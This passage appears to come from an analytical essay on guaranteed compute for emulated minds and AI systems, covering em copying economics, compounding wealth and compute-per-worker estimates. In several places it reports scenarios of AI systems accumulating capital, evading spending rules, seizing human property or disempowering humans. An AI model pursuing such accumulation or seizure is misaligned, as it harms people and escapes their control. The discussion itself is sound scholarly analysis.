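In the 1994 paper, the em population stops growing either when hardly any capable em thinks another copy worth making at the going wage, or when a copy can't earn enough to pay for its hardware. Guaranteeing compute to every new copy would remove the second limit. In the example, a new copy would then need only $70 a year to cover its share of training and the inducement. Copying could continue after the wage fell below $2,000, and ems without a guarantee would then be unable to pay for their hardware. The population would stop growing only when ems no longer wanted copies, the factories couldn't keep up, or the funder ran out of money.

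If every em is guaranteed an allotment of compute, copying is a way to acquire more. Suppose a public fund of $2 billion a year gives each of a million ems $2,000 worth of hardware, and one em makes 999,999 copies of itself. If the fund stays the same size, each allotment drops to about $1,000, and that one lineage now receives about half of the fund, or $1 billion a year, without having sold anything or outcompeted anyone. Even an em who didn't care for the company of its copies would have a strong reason to make them.

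Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds have as good a claim to a universal basic income as people do, they can quickly multiply and exhaust the budget. An equal payment would then shrink below what a human needs, towards what a digital mind needs. They add that any universal safety net would soon require rules on the reproduction of digital minds, whereas a human society could put off such rules for a very long time.

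Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world where people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that human societies would then restrict reproduction, and mention that governments could issue a limited number of permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. At 5% interest, a bond to cover $2,000 of hardware a year forever would be $40,000. The em with guaranteed hardware could save that much in about 20 years, but the ordinary em would need 2,000 years. Interest rates in an economy as fast as Hanson's would be far higher and the bond far smaller, but the em with guaranteed hardware would still save 101 times as fast. A bond would therefore protect the fund but leave reproduction mainly to those who already had guaranteed hardware.

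For elections, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their own voting power with them. Applied to compute, the same rule would guarantee each lineage one allotment for its copies to divide. A lineage with hardware for one em at human speed could run ten copies at a tenth of that speed. The copies could specialize, but together they would get about as much done as one em at full speed. The guarantee would scarcely matter to a large clan. If ten thousand ordinary copies on rented hardware each saved $20 a year, the clan would save $200,000 a year, a hundred times what a single guaranteed allotment would add.

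Dividing guaranteed compute by lineage requires someone to decide where a lineage ends. Hanson describes emulated minds who copy themselves at many different times, producing a "zoo of entities" with varying degrees of similarity. Copies are nearly the same person an hour after they separate, but may share little except a childhood after a subjective century. To claim a second allotment, a lineage might want to pass off some of its members as unrelated.

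Limits on copying can also encourage slavery. Hanson warns in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that wages far above the cost of running an em tempt people to copy ems against their will and put them to work in secret. If an em costs $10 a year to run and its work sells for $100, each hidden slave yields $90 a year. He takes the argument from a column by the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which spread when land was plentiful and free laborers could have earned good wages. At subsistence wages there is little to gain. In Hanson's example of that case, someone who stole a copy would avoid paying for training and inducement, and would make $70 on $2,000 of hardware.

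A guarantee alone doesn't create this temptation, since it changes neither the market wage nor the cost of hardware. Permits and quotas do create it, and if they held the wage at $6,000, each hidden copy would earn its captor $4,000 a year. Hanson would let wages fall, because he thinks the alternative is continual inspection of every object that might contain a computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, mainly because people could otherwise secretly mistreat the digital minds running on them. A per-copy guarantee with strict limits on copying would therefore need a lot of policing. A per-lineage guarantee would need less, because it gives nobody extra hardware for making copies.

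### Copies that act as one

In the models described so far, each em looks after its own savings. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor ems who don't. He defines a *superorganism* as a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save an em's state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. An em that cared about its survival would resist both practices. Some people might not resist them. In a survey that Shulman cites, more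 than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere.

Where wages barely cover rent, even a modest productivity advantage lets the superorganism bid more for hardware. This raises rents until self-concerned ems who live on their wages can no longer afford to run. Guaranteed hardware would let those ems keep running, which is perhaps the best argument for it in this literature. It would not keep them employed, because the superorganism could still undercut them.

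A superorganism could also limit its own copying to keep the price of its work above cost, whereas any member of an ordinary clan might make many copies and drive the price down. The superorganism might therefore collect both the rental value of its guaranteed hardware and a monopoly profit. If each of its 10,000 members had guaranteed hardware, its shared fund would grow by at least $20.2 million a year.

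Hanson disputes most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that values are more unified within one brain than across a family, and within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. Copies who adapt to different jobs can't merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved template loses much of that learning. He also thinks property, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains without self-sacrifice. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware.

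The two accounts have more similar implications for a compute guarantee than their dispute suggests. Hanson expects members of a clan to trust one another more than family members do now, and expects clans to serve as units of finance, liability and politics. Copies can pool their savings without being willing to die for each other, and pooling is enough to turn many small guarantees into one large holding.

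### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepts cheap ems for the sake of argument but rejects much of what Hanson infers from them. He calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In his review on Econlib, he argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or any essential task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the others. Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. Even if ems arrived, he would consider one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling generous.

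Caplan's argument is stronger, since little supports the figure of one month, but the wage formula does not depend on that figure. Shulman describes ems copying themselves until the price of computing rose to meet their falling wages. If zoning kept new hardware scarce, wages and the price of computing would meet at a higher level. Rent would still make up most of the wage, and a guarantee of existing hardware would be worth more than in Hanson's boom.

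The second dispute concerns who would keep the money ems earn. Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. He argues that most humans wouldn't regard them as human, and that humans would initially choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up to. Employers would select docile people and use test copies to learn exactly how much an em can do, so they could punish any copy that did less. He answers the objection that fear makes people work badly by citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built the bomb quickly under threat of death.

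Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery* that the rights to control a worker's pain, actions and income are separate, and one owner need not hold all three. Full control suited galleys, mines and plantations. Where work called for judgment, owners tended to leave slaves some discretion and income, and Hanson thinks debt would usually serve an em's creators as well as slavery would. He reports that even in the Roman Empire and the American South, only about 10% of people were slaves. The first scans would also destroy the brain, so the first ems would be volunteers, who would be very unlikely to agree to slavery.

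History doesn't settle the dispute, since no slave owner could test a worker by copying him, but the answer affects who benefits from guaranteed compute. If Caplan is right, an em with guaranteed hardware still earns $2,070, and its owner keeps the $2,020 left after training. The guarantee would then subsidize slaveholders. Under Hanson's milder arrangement, a creditor with a claim on the em's income could take much of that money. The guarantee makes an em richer only if the em has a right to its own income.

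Caplan also thinks that Hanson understates how well off humans would be. People would own most of the em economy, and Caplan compares them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars. But their wealth would last only as long as ems respected their property, and Hanson's ems experience millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly a hundred generations. Hanson calls a peaceful retirement for humans only "a reasonable hope". In a comment on Caplan's account of their debate (Econlib, 2016), he puts the chance that ems exterminate humanity within a year at 30% at most.

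### From ems to present AI models

Hanson expected ems to come first. He told Gizmodo that, at the pace he had seen, other kinds of AI would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. Language models arrived while brain emulation was still a proposal, but part of his analysis still applies to them. In the 2012 talk, he derives the population explosion and the fall in wages from robots in general, assuming only that factories can make substitutes for workers and that people can copy those substitutes. But his claims about saving, families and politics depend on ems being psychologically human.

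The wage formula needs two changes to fit a present AI model. It no longer needs an inducement, because the developer trains the model to do the work it is given. It must instead include whatever the developer charges above cost, because the company owns the weights and decides who may run them. If a model cost $1 billion to train and ran for 500 million chip-hours, training would add $2 to the price of each chip-hour, or 20 cents with ten times as much use. An ordinary em could save only its inducement, so an ordinary AI system in the same position could save nothing. Any savings would have to come from guaranteed compute or from better work than its competitors could offer.

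An AI system could also lose earnings to the company that owns its weights. A language model begins as a company's asset, whereas an em begins as a person who has property and legal standing and can refuse to be scanned. Bostrom and Shulman think the economics of software might require limits on a single copy's freedom to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies, since nobody would pay to train a model if any copy could sell itself. A system with guaranteed compute might then need its developer's permission to work for anyone else, and the developer could ask for most of the proceeds. A system built on a model whose weights were published under permissive terms would owe no license fee. Such models resemble the "open source" ems in Hanson's interview, who let anyone copy them.

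An emulated mind or AI system also needs a reason to save. An em remembers its life, expects to grow old and may worry about retirement. Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, and a copy that finishes a task keeps only the text its operator chooses to store. A model that answers a question and stops has no reason to save. But engineers can give an agent a memory, an account and a long-term goal, and the savings example would then apply to it as it does to an em.

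Caplan's prediction of docility fits AI systems better than it fits ems. Employers of ems could only choose among human personalities, whereas AI developers train for obedience directly. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that, given demand for compliant workers, copying one unusually compliant mind could create an enormous exploited underclass.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, copying it produces a population with identical motives. A thousand copies that each want a certain company to prosper are natural allies, but they would be rivals if each wanted to prosper itself. Ems mostly want to prosper themselves, which is why Shulman's superorganisms would need special selection and testing. Present models mostly take their aims from whoever is using them, so two copies may bargain on opposite sides of a sale. Compute guaranteed to those copies would serve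 their users' separate aims, unless training had also given the copies a common aim that outlasted their instructions.

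## Growth models of reinvestment and compounding

An em that saves $2,020 a year has little power, even if its colleagues save much less. It could gain more by reinvesting its income in compute or other assets that yield further income. Reinvested income compounds, so given enough time, a small difference in growth rates outweighs a large difference in starting wealth. Most of the theory of how far compounding can go comes from a debate about inequality among humans, which economists and bloggers revived in the winter of 2025–26.

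### Why accumulation has limited itself so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all work.

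Trammell and Patel use "capital" to mean everything productive other than labor, from scissors to chips. As long as capital needs people to use it, each addition is worth less than the last. Suppose 100 machines rent for $10 a day each, and their owners build another 100 without finding more workers to run them. If the rent drops to $4, the owners together earn $800 a day instead of $1,000, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment. One owner can still outgrow the others, but owners as a group cannot keep increasing their share of income by saving more. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40%. They also cite a review of 2,419 published estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States.

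Full automation removes this check. If machines can build, run and repair machines, doubling their number can double output, and the rent need not fall. In the simplest version, output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is what a dollar of it produces in a year. If the economy saves a fraction *s* of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear and obsolescence each year, capital grows at *sA* − δ a year, as long as *A* does not fall. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several strands of this literature and finds that automating production fully would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share of income.

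Even then, inequality would not necessarily grow. If everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate and its distribution would not change. Trammell and Patel expect saving and returns to differ, as they do now. The wealth of people who save more and earn higher returns would grow faster than other people's, and falling returns would no longer slow it.

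The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in an earlier forum essay. In his simplest model, someone who gains 1% of the world's resources may keep a 1% share for a very long time. He suggests that history has not worked this way because people are the most important resource, and no one who owns wealth today can control the next generation. Machines and their output, by contrast, can be owned.

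### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a holder earns a net return *r* on its wealth, after depreciation, taxes and fees, and reinvests a fraction *s* of those earnings. Its wealth grows at the rate

*g*ₕ = *s* × *r*.

If the economy's total wealth grows at the rate *g*ₑ, the holder's share after *t* years is

share(*t*) = share(0) × exp((*g*ₕ − *g*ₑ) × *t*),

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Only the gap between the two rates affects the share.

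If a holder's wealth grows at 20% a year in an economy that grows at 15%, the gap is 5 points and the holder's share multiplies by 100 when exp(0.05*t*) = 100, which takes about 92 years. A holder that started with a thousandth of a percent of the world's wealth would then have a tenth of a percent. The economy would grow a million times larger over the same period, so the example assumes almost a century of growth far faster than any country has sustained. With a gap of 50 points, the same increase in share would take nine years. Predictions that a patient investor will end up owning the world through compounding depend heavily on this gap, but few of them include an estimate of it.

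The formula needs correcting for a large holder, because the holder's own growth is part of the economy's growth. One correction is to compare the holder's wealth with everyone else's, rather than with the whole economy's. If a holder starts with 1% of all wealth and its wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it has about half of the total after 92 years.

The second case is a fixed allotment whose holder reinvests nothing. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which is close to recent estimates, the allotment's share falls to a hundredth of its original size in just under five years. A system granted 1% of the world's compute would then have 0.01%. It would have the same amount of compute and could think as fast as on the day of the grant, but it would have lost almost all its influence on the market.

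Reinvestment slows this dilution, but how much depends on prices. In a podcast that Patel published in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that if one robot could make 100 robots in a year, the interest rate would be about 10,000% measured in robots, but far lower measured in consumer goods if robots were getting cheaper. The same holds for chips. If a holder's wealth grows by a fifth each year while the price of computing falls by 40%, its money buys twice as much compute each year as the year before. Total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so the holder's share still shrinks, though it would take over 17 years to fall to a hundredth of its starting level, and the holder's wealth in dollars might be growing faster than everyone else's during that time.

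### An AI system as the patient saver

If redistribution fails, Trammell and Patel expect the world's wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest to maximize long-run growth, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They are writing about people, families and charitable trusts. They mention AI agents as investment advisers and note that AIs may find it easier than humans to commit to a policy, but they do not consider an AI that owns the capital, so applying their conditions to one is an inference.

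An AI's clearest advantage would be in saving, because a guarantee that covered its running costs would let it reinvest everything it earned. That alone could produce the gap in the first case. If everyone earns a 20% return and the average owner reinvests three quarters of it, the AI's capital grows at 20% while the average owner's grows at 15%.

Whether an AI system would reinvest its earnings depends on what it wants. A system that valued its own experience might use its compute to run longer or faster and have nothing left to invest. In the June 2026 discussion, Trammell argued that whoever never tires of having more capital will, if rational, save more and end up with most of the wealth. Patel extended the point to AIs, arguing that selection would favor agents and firms that grow, whatever they were greedy for. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, objected that preferences don't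 usually work that way, and that titans of industry have historically accumulated fortunes and then built libraries. He had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions who kept accumulating would be enough to produce this result. That suggestion is the stronger point, because compounding increases the exceptions' share of the wealth every year.

Trammell also noted that the exceptions have always existed. They have not taken over because heirs squandered their money or foundations spent it. This usually happens after the owner dies, and an AI need not die. But its model would become outdated, and it would have to decide whether to let a newer one manage its fortune. If the newer model had different aims, the AI would face the same problem that human dynasties have had with their children.

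Skill at investing would probably not raise an AI holder's return much above that of a human who hired the same kind of system. Trammell and Patel expect that once AIs manage investments, people with the same budget for advice will be able to buy equally good advice. A few investors might profit from private knowledge early on, but that knowledge would lose its value. The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* reaches the more extreme conclusion that the fastest compounder eventually absorbs everyone else, because an agent that can copy itself never gets too big to manage well. But it also says that smart agents would reach similar conclusions about where to invest, and it attributes the winners' lead mainly to early access and luck.

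Appetite for risk could matter more. Trammell and Patel refer to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth. If a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule recommends staking a fifth of one's wealth on every round. A gambler who does so grows richer by about 2% a round in the long run. One who stakes half has a higher expected gain on each round, but typically loses about 3% a round over a long series, because each loss halves the wealth left to bet. Under stylized conditions, investors who stay close to the rule end up with nearly all the wealth.

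A system with guaranteed compute can take bigger risks than other investors because it can lose all its money and keep running. With 5,000 chip-hours a month, worth $13,700 at the October 2026 price, it could make up a $100,000 loss in just over seven months.

### A guaranteed flow and an owned stock

A compute guarantee is normally a *flow* of a certain number of chip-hours each month. The flow stops if the grantor breaks its promise, and unused chip-hours cannot be saved. To accumulate anything, the holder has to sell the compute, or the work done with it, and invest the money. This turns the flow into a *stock* of savings, which the holder can sell, borrow against or move abroad.

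A holder that saves the whole flow does as well in the long run as one that starts with a lump sum. If the flow begins at *F* dollars a year and grows at the rate γ, and savings earn *r*, the equivalent lump sum is

*F* / (*r* − γ), provided that *r* is greater than γ.

The table applies this to the 5,000 chip-hours, which bring in $164,400 in the first year. The holder saves all the income at a 20% return. The three guarantees differ only in how they are defined. The first is for hours on the same old chips, whose rent is assumed to fall 30% a year. The second is for enough compute to keep the rent constant. The third is for a share of total compute, and the rent from that share is assumed to grow 15% a year.

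| Guarantee | Annual rent after ten years | Savings after ten years | Equivalent lump sum today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the same chips | $4,600 | $2.2 million | $295,000 |
| Constant rental value | $164,400 | $5.3 million | $822,000 |
| Share of the total | $737,000 | $9.6 million | $3.3 million |

The same first-year grant can therefore be worth eleven times as much under one definition as under another. If the rental value of a guaranteed share grew at a higher rate than savings earn, no lump sum could match it in the long run.

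The holder of old chips still saves $2.2 million, mostly from rent in the first few years, and those savings keep their value even though its compute has become almost worthless. Dilution therefore protects others from a fixed allotment only if the holder cannot invest the earnings it receives while the allotment is still valuable.

### Depreciation, spending rules and taxes

The return *r* in these formulas is net of costs, including depreciation, which is large for chips. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, chips bought for $100,000 would be worth about $17,000 after five years, and they would have to earn annual rent of 50% of their value, after electricity, to yield a net 20%. Someone who receives a guaranteed flow of compute doesn't bear this loss, because the grantor has to replace the hardware. The loss in value is not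 inevitable, though. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier, because better models had made the same chip useful for more valuable work.

A grantor worried about accumulation could forbid the holder from saving. Trammell and Patel discuss a minimum spending rate for wealthy people, modeled on the American rule that foundations spend 5% of their assets a year. For the holder in the first case, a 5% rule would lower growth from 20% to 15%, just enough to stop its share from rising. Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so the minimum would have to rise with them. They also warn that people might "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. An AI system could easily do this by using its compute to write better software for itself, or by doing favors for a company that would later return them,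 while its bank balance stayed at zero.

Taxes on returns or on wealth reduce *r* directly. A 25% tax on returns would also cut the holder's return in the first case from 20% to 15%. But if everyone pays the same rate, the wealth of the most patient savers still grows fastest. Trammell and Patel point out that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would still end in complete concentration of capital. They favor a tax on capital that rises with wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* stresses that its results depend on its model's assumptions. In that model, taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient of wealth (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one owner has everything) from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income taxes combined with a basic income barely changed it.

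Consumption and inheritance taxes would collect nothing from an AI that never consumes or dies. Taxing wealth requires finding it, and the simulation's wealth tax applies only to residents, so owners abroad don't pay it. Trammell and Patel think full automation will make capital more mobile. If an investor sends all new investment to a low-tax country, having twice as much there as in the high-tax country takes around a decade at a 5% return and a year at a 100% return.

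Small holders also can't make some of the best investments, because these often have a minimum size. Piketty found that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones, because they could pay for better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares ordinary savers can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

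Suppose private investments return 25% but cost $100,000 a year in research and legal fees, while an index fund (a fund that holds a slice of the whole stock market) returns 15% at no cost. Private investments are worthwhile only for someone with more than $1 million to invest. A system that saved $164,400 a year in the index fund would reach that amount in a little over four years. Private investments might become worthwhile sooner if the system could do the research with its own compute. Trammell is not very worried about this obstacle. In the June 2026 discussion, he guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy.

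### Can capital grow without limit?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make it much easier to replace labor, but disputes that capital must then take all income. Owners keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus the return they require for delaying consumption. If depreciation is 30% and owners require 3% for waiting, accumulation can continue indefinitely only if each new dollar of capital always produces more than 33 cents a year, however much capital already exists. If a shortage of land or energy pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70%, with labor keeping the rest. He adds that rapid progress raises depreciation, because better new chips make existing ones lose value faster.

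A patient AI can increase its share of capital even when total capital is not growing. Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not guarantee endless growth, but this limit only slows such an AI, though by a great deal. Suppose total capital is constant, capital earns 3% a year after depreciation, and the average owner consumes all of that income. A holder that reinvests everything still grows at 3% and multiplies its share by 100 in about 154 years. As its saving pushed the return below 3%, less patient owners would start to run down their capital, and its share would rise faster.

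He also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to a tax by saving less until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them, and wages fall because workers have less capital to work with. The argument depends on savers who would rather consume than accept a lower return. An AI that saved everything regardless of the return would bear the tax itself unless it could move its capital elsewhere.

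Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he asks why anyone should care who owns the robots if robots can give everyone whatever they want. That is a fair question about living standards, but a holder's wealth could still buy influence over people who lack nothing.

Thompson's case for continued human work bears more directly on how much capital could earn. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and people moved into jobs that nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep paying for things because a human made them. An experiment Imas described in June 2026 offers some support. People offered much more for a one-of-a-kind art print by a human than for one by an AI. The human print lost much of its value when buyers heard that there were 500 copies, while the AI print's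 value did not change. If people spend most of their money on human work, capital's share of income stays limited, and so does the income of whoever accumulates capital. Trammell replies in a later Forethought essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that labor's share will probably approach zero eventually. He adds that his conclusions about influence would hardly change if labor's share settled below 5%, or if a few star entertainers earned nearly all of it.

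### Would the old owners keep their lead?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the debate leaves out the most likely winners, the AIs themselves. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but rejects the unstated premise that humans will keep owning the capital. If AIs are allowed to own property, he argues, the best returns will go to AIs whose task is to earn them, and AIs will end up with all the property. If they are not allowed to, they will find it hard to do business. He also doubts that property rights would survive such a change, and thinks AIs might agree to seize human property while respecting one another's. Thompson also finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain under human control and today's property law.

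Compounding alone would not quickly give AIs all of the world's wealth. If they began with a millionth of it and their wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than humans' wealth, they would need about 276 years to reach half. They would get there much sooner if they earned far higher returns than human investors could, but Trammell and Patel expect that humans could hire equally good advisers. Seizure would be faster, but a group able to seize the world's property would have little need for a compute guarantee.

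An older argument gives a reason to expect a larger gap. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, but industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital with much higher returns than land, and their builders often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats could in principle have bought a share of everything, but much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet or did not need outside money.

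Beren expects AI agents to build up capital in the same way, even if humans own everything at the start. Owners can't know exactly what their compute is worth to each customer, so they charge one market price. An agent that can earn $4 from a chip-hour that rents for $2.74 keeps $1.26. Beren argues that if 1% of the value created in each round of growth goes to newcomers this way, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate, their share would halve in 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents capture less than half of new value, in which case seven rounds would leave them with under 1%.

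These figures assume that value leaks in only one direction, but newcomers also lose value to later newcomers, some of whom are human. In the comments on the forum copy, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and others replied that this counts only the families that survived. Another commenter argued that humans would keep most of the capital if their AIs were both loyal and competitive, and compared this to a history in which a matching share of the industrialists had worked for the aristocrats.

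The main disagreement is over whether AI systems keep what they earn. Trammell and Patel recognize that entrepreneurs have regularly displaced old money, but expect this to end once the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Beren's agents keep their earnings. Granting AI systems compute would move the world towards Beren's case if the systems also had a right to the proceeds, but would leave it in Trammell and Patel's if their owners collected the proceeds.

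A guaranteed claim to a fixed number of today's chips might remain secure but matter less and less by the 2040s, as the aristocracy's country estates did. Savings spread across the economy would be safer, though Beren doubts that anyone can spread them widely enough.

### Saving before advanced AI arrives

If early wealth will matter so much, people should already be competing for it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition. In the model, households don't know when AI will replace all human labor, but they know that it would then do the same total amount of work, and that each household's share of this AI labor would depend on its wealth at that moment. A parameter λ sets how strongly the share depends on wealth. A household 10% richer than average controls 10% more AI labor than average when λ is 1, and about 46% more when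 λ is 4. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when the AI arrives.

With λ at 1, one-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on which of two sets of forecasts households believe, compared with 3% when wealth has no effect on who controls AI labor. Households at first save around 80% of output. Because they all save equally, none gains on the others, and they would all be better off if they could agree to stop. Maresca calls these saving rates extreme and expects real behavior to be milder. The model gives every household the same wealth and beliefs, so it cannot show which households would get ahead if these differed.

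Even so, it has two inferred implications for an AI holder. First, a system that saves everything has less of an advantage over rivals who already save 80% than over people who spend most of what they earn. Second, a household gets a claim on AI labor only through capital, excluding bonds, that it owns when the AI arrives. Under that rule, a system with a generous guaranteed flow and no savings would receive nothing, while one that had spent a few years turning the same flow into capital would receive a share.

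## Measurements of how much work a unit of compute buys

How fast an AI system could compound its wealth depends on how much a chip-hour earns, which depends on how much useful work a chip-hour does. Restrepo's model represents this with α, the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human work. Published measurements now allow a rough estimate of α for the work that current models can do.

### Workers per chip

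In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Its unit is the *human-equivalent worker*, the amount of AI activity that does one person's daily work on tasks the AI can do. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number needed to match one person's day of work.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first used press reports to put OpenAI's hardware at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, with about 44% of it running models for users and the rest training them or running experiments. The 480,000 chips serving users perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent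 each day. Epoch assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch's combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. One method compares tokens with human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by about 80 million workers. The other method compares the tokens a model uses on a task with the time skilled people took, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion would do a day's work for 2.4 to 24 million people. The second method deserves more weight because it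 measures finished work, though only in software. Epoch's overall median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Dividing the number of workers by 480,000 chips gives a median of about 15 workers per chip, with a range from 0.8 to 625. A chip runs for 24 hours a day and a person works for eight, so an hour of human work takes about 0.2 chip-hours at the median. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, that costs 56 cents, with a range from about 1 cent to $10. A guarantee of 5,000 chip-hours a month, equivalent to about seven chips running continuously, would provide the work of roughly 100 people at the median and six at the low end.

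These figures apply only to tasks the model can do. Fifteen human-equivalent workers can do as much debugging, for example, as 15 people who did nothing else. But they can't take over the jobs of 15 employees because, as Epoch stresses, people do many things that current systems can't do with any amount of compute.

An older method compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day could run about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain method assumes a brain that runs all day, while the token methods count an eight-hour shift. Using eight hours for both gives about 350,000 workers and reduces the ratio to 20. The brain figure is also very uncertain. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the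 top of the range Restrepo uses, OpenAI's chips could run only about a hundred brains. The brain method may be useful for estimating what an emulated mind would need, but it gives little information about a language model, which works differently.

### Newer chips and the work done per megawatt

Epoch's rate is over a year old, and both models and hardware have changed since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, agentic inference capacity, the amount of work that the world's chips can do running AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The faster growth reflects memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the capacity index includes both. After an hour of work, an agent has a long record of what it has read and done, and a chip can spend more time fetching that record from memory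 than calculating with it.

The average unit of compute can run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). If agents needed as many tokens per task as before, Epoch's figure of 15 workers per chip would rise to about 26 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power also grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If it did so again, and the share used for running models stayed the same, the two gains together would have turned the 7 million workers into about 50 million. This extrapolation is at least as uncertain as the original figure.

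The holder of a fixed set of old chips gets none of this improvement. In the year that Epoch measured, the holder's share of the world's compute would have fallen to 38% of its starting value. Its share of the capacity to run agents, which is what matters for earning money, would have fallen further, to 22%.

A guarantee in megawatts would fare much better. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI hardware and models, launched a benchmark that measures how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The testers recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. They replay these sessions on a set of chips, adding simultaneous agents until the system can no longer serve them at a set speed. They then divide the largest number it can serve by the power the chips draw.

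NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips, published results for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at a target of 30 tokens a second. An *agent* here means only a session in progress, so the table also converts agents into equivalent human workers. The conversion assumes each agent produces 30 tokens a second around the clock, or 2.6 million a day, and that a day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the same range as for GPT-5.

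| | H200 (older chip) | GB300 (newer chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 |
| Workers per chip (inferred) | 0.5 to 4.5 | 19 to 186 |
| Workers per megawatt (inferred) | 800 to 8,400 | 20,000 to 200,000 |

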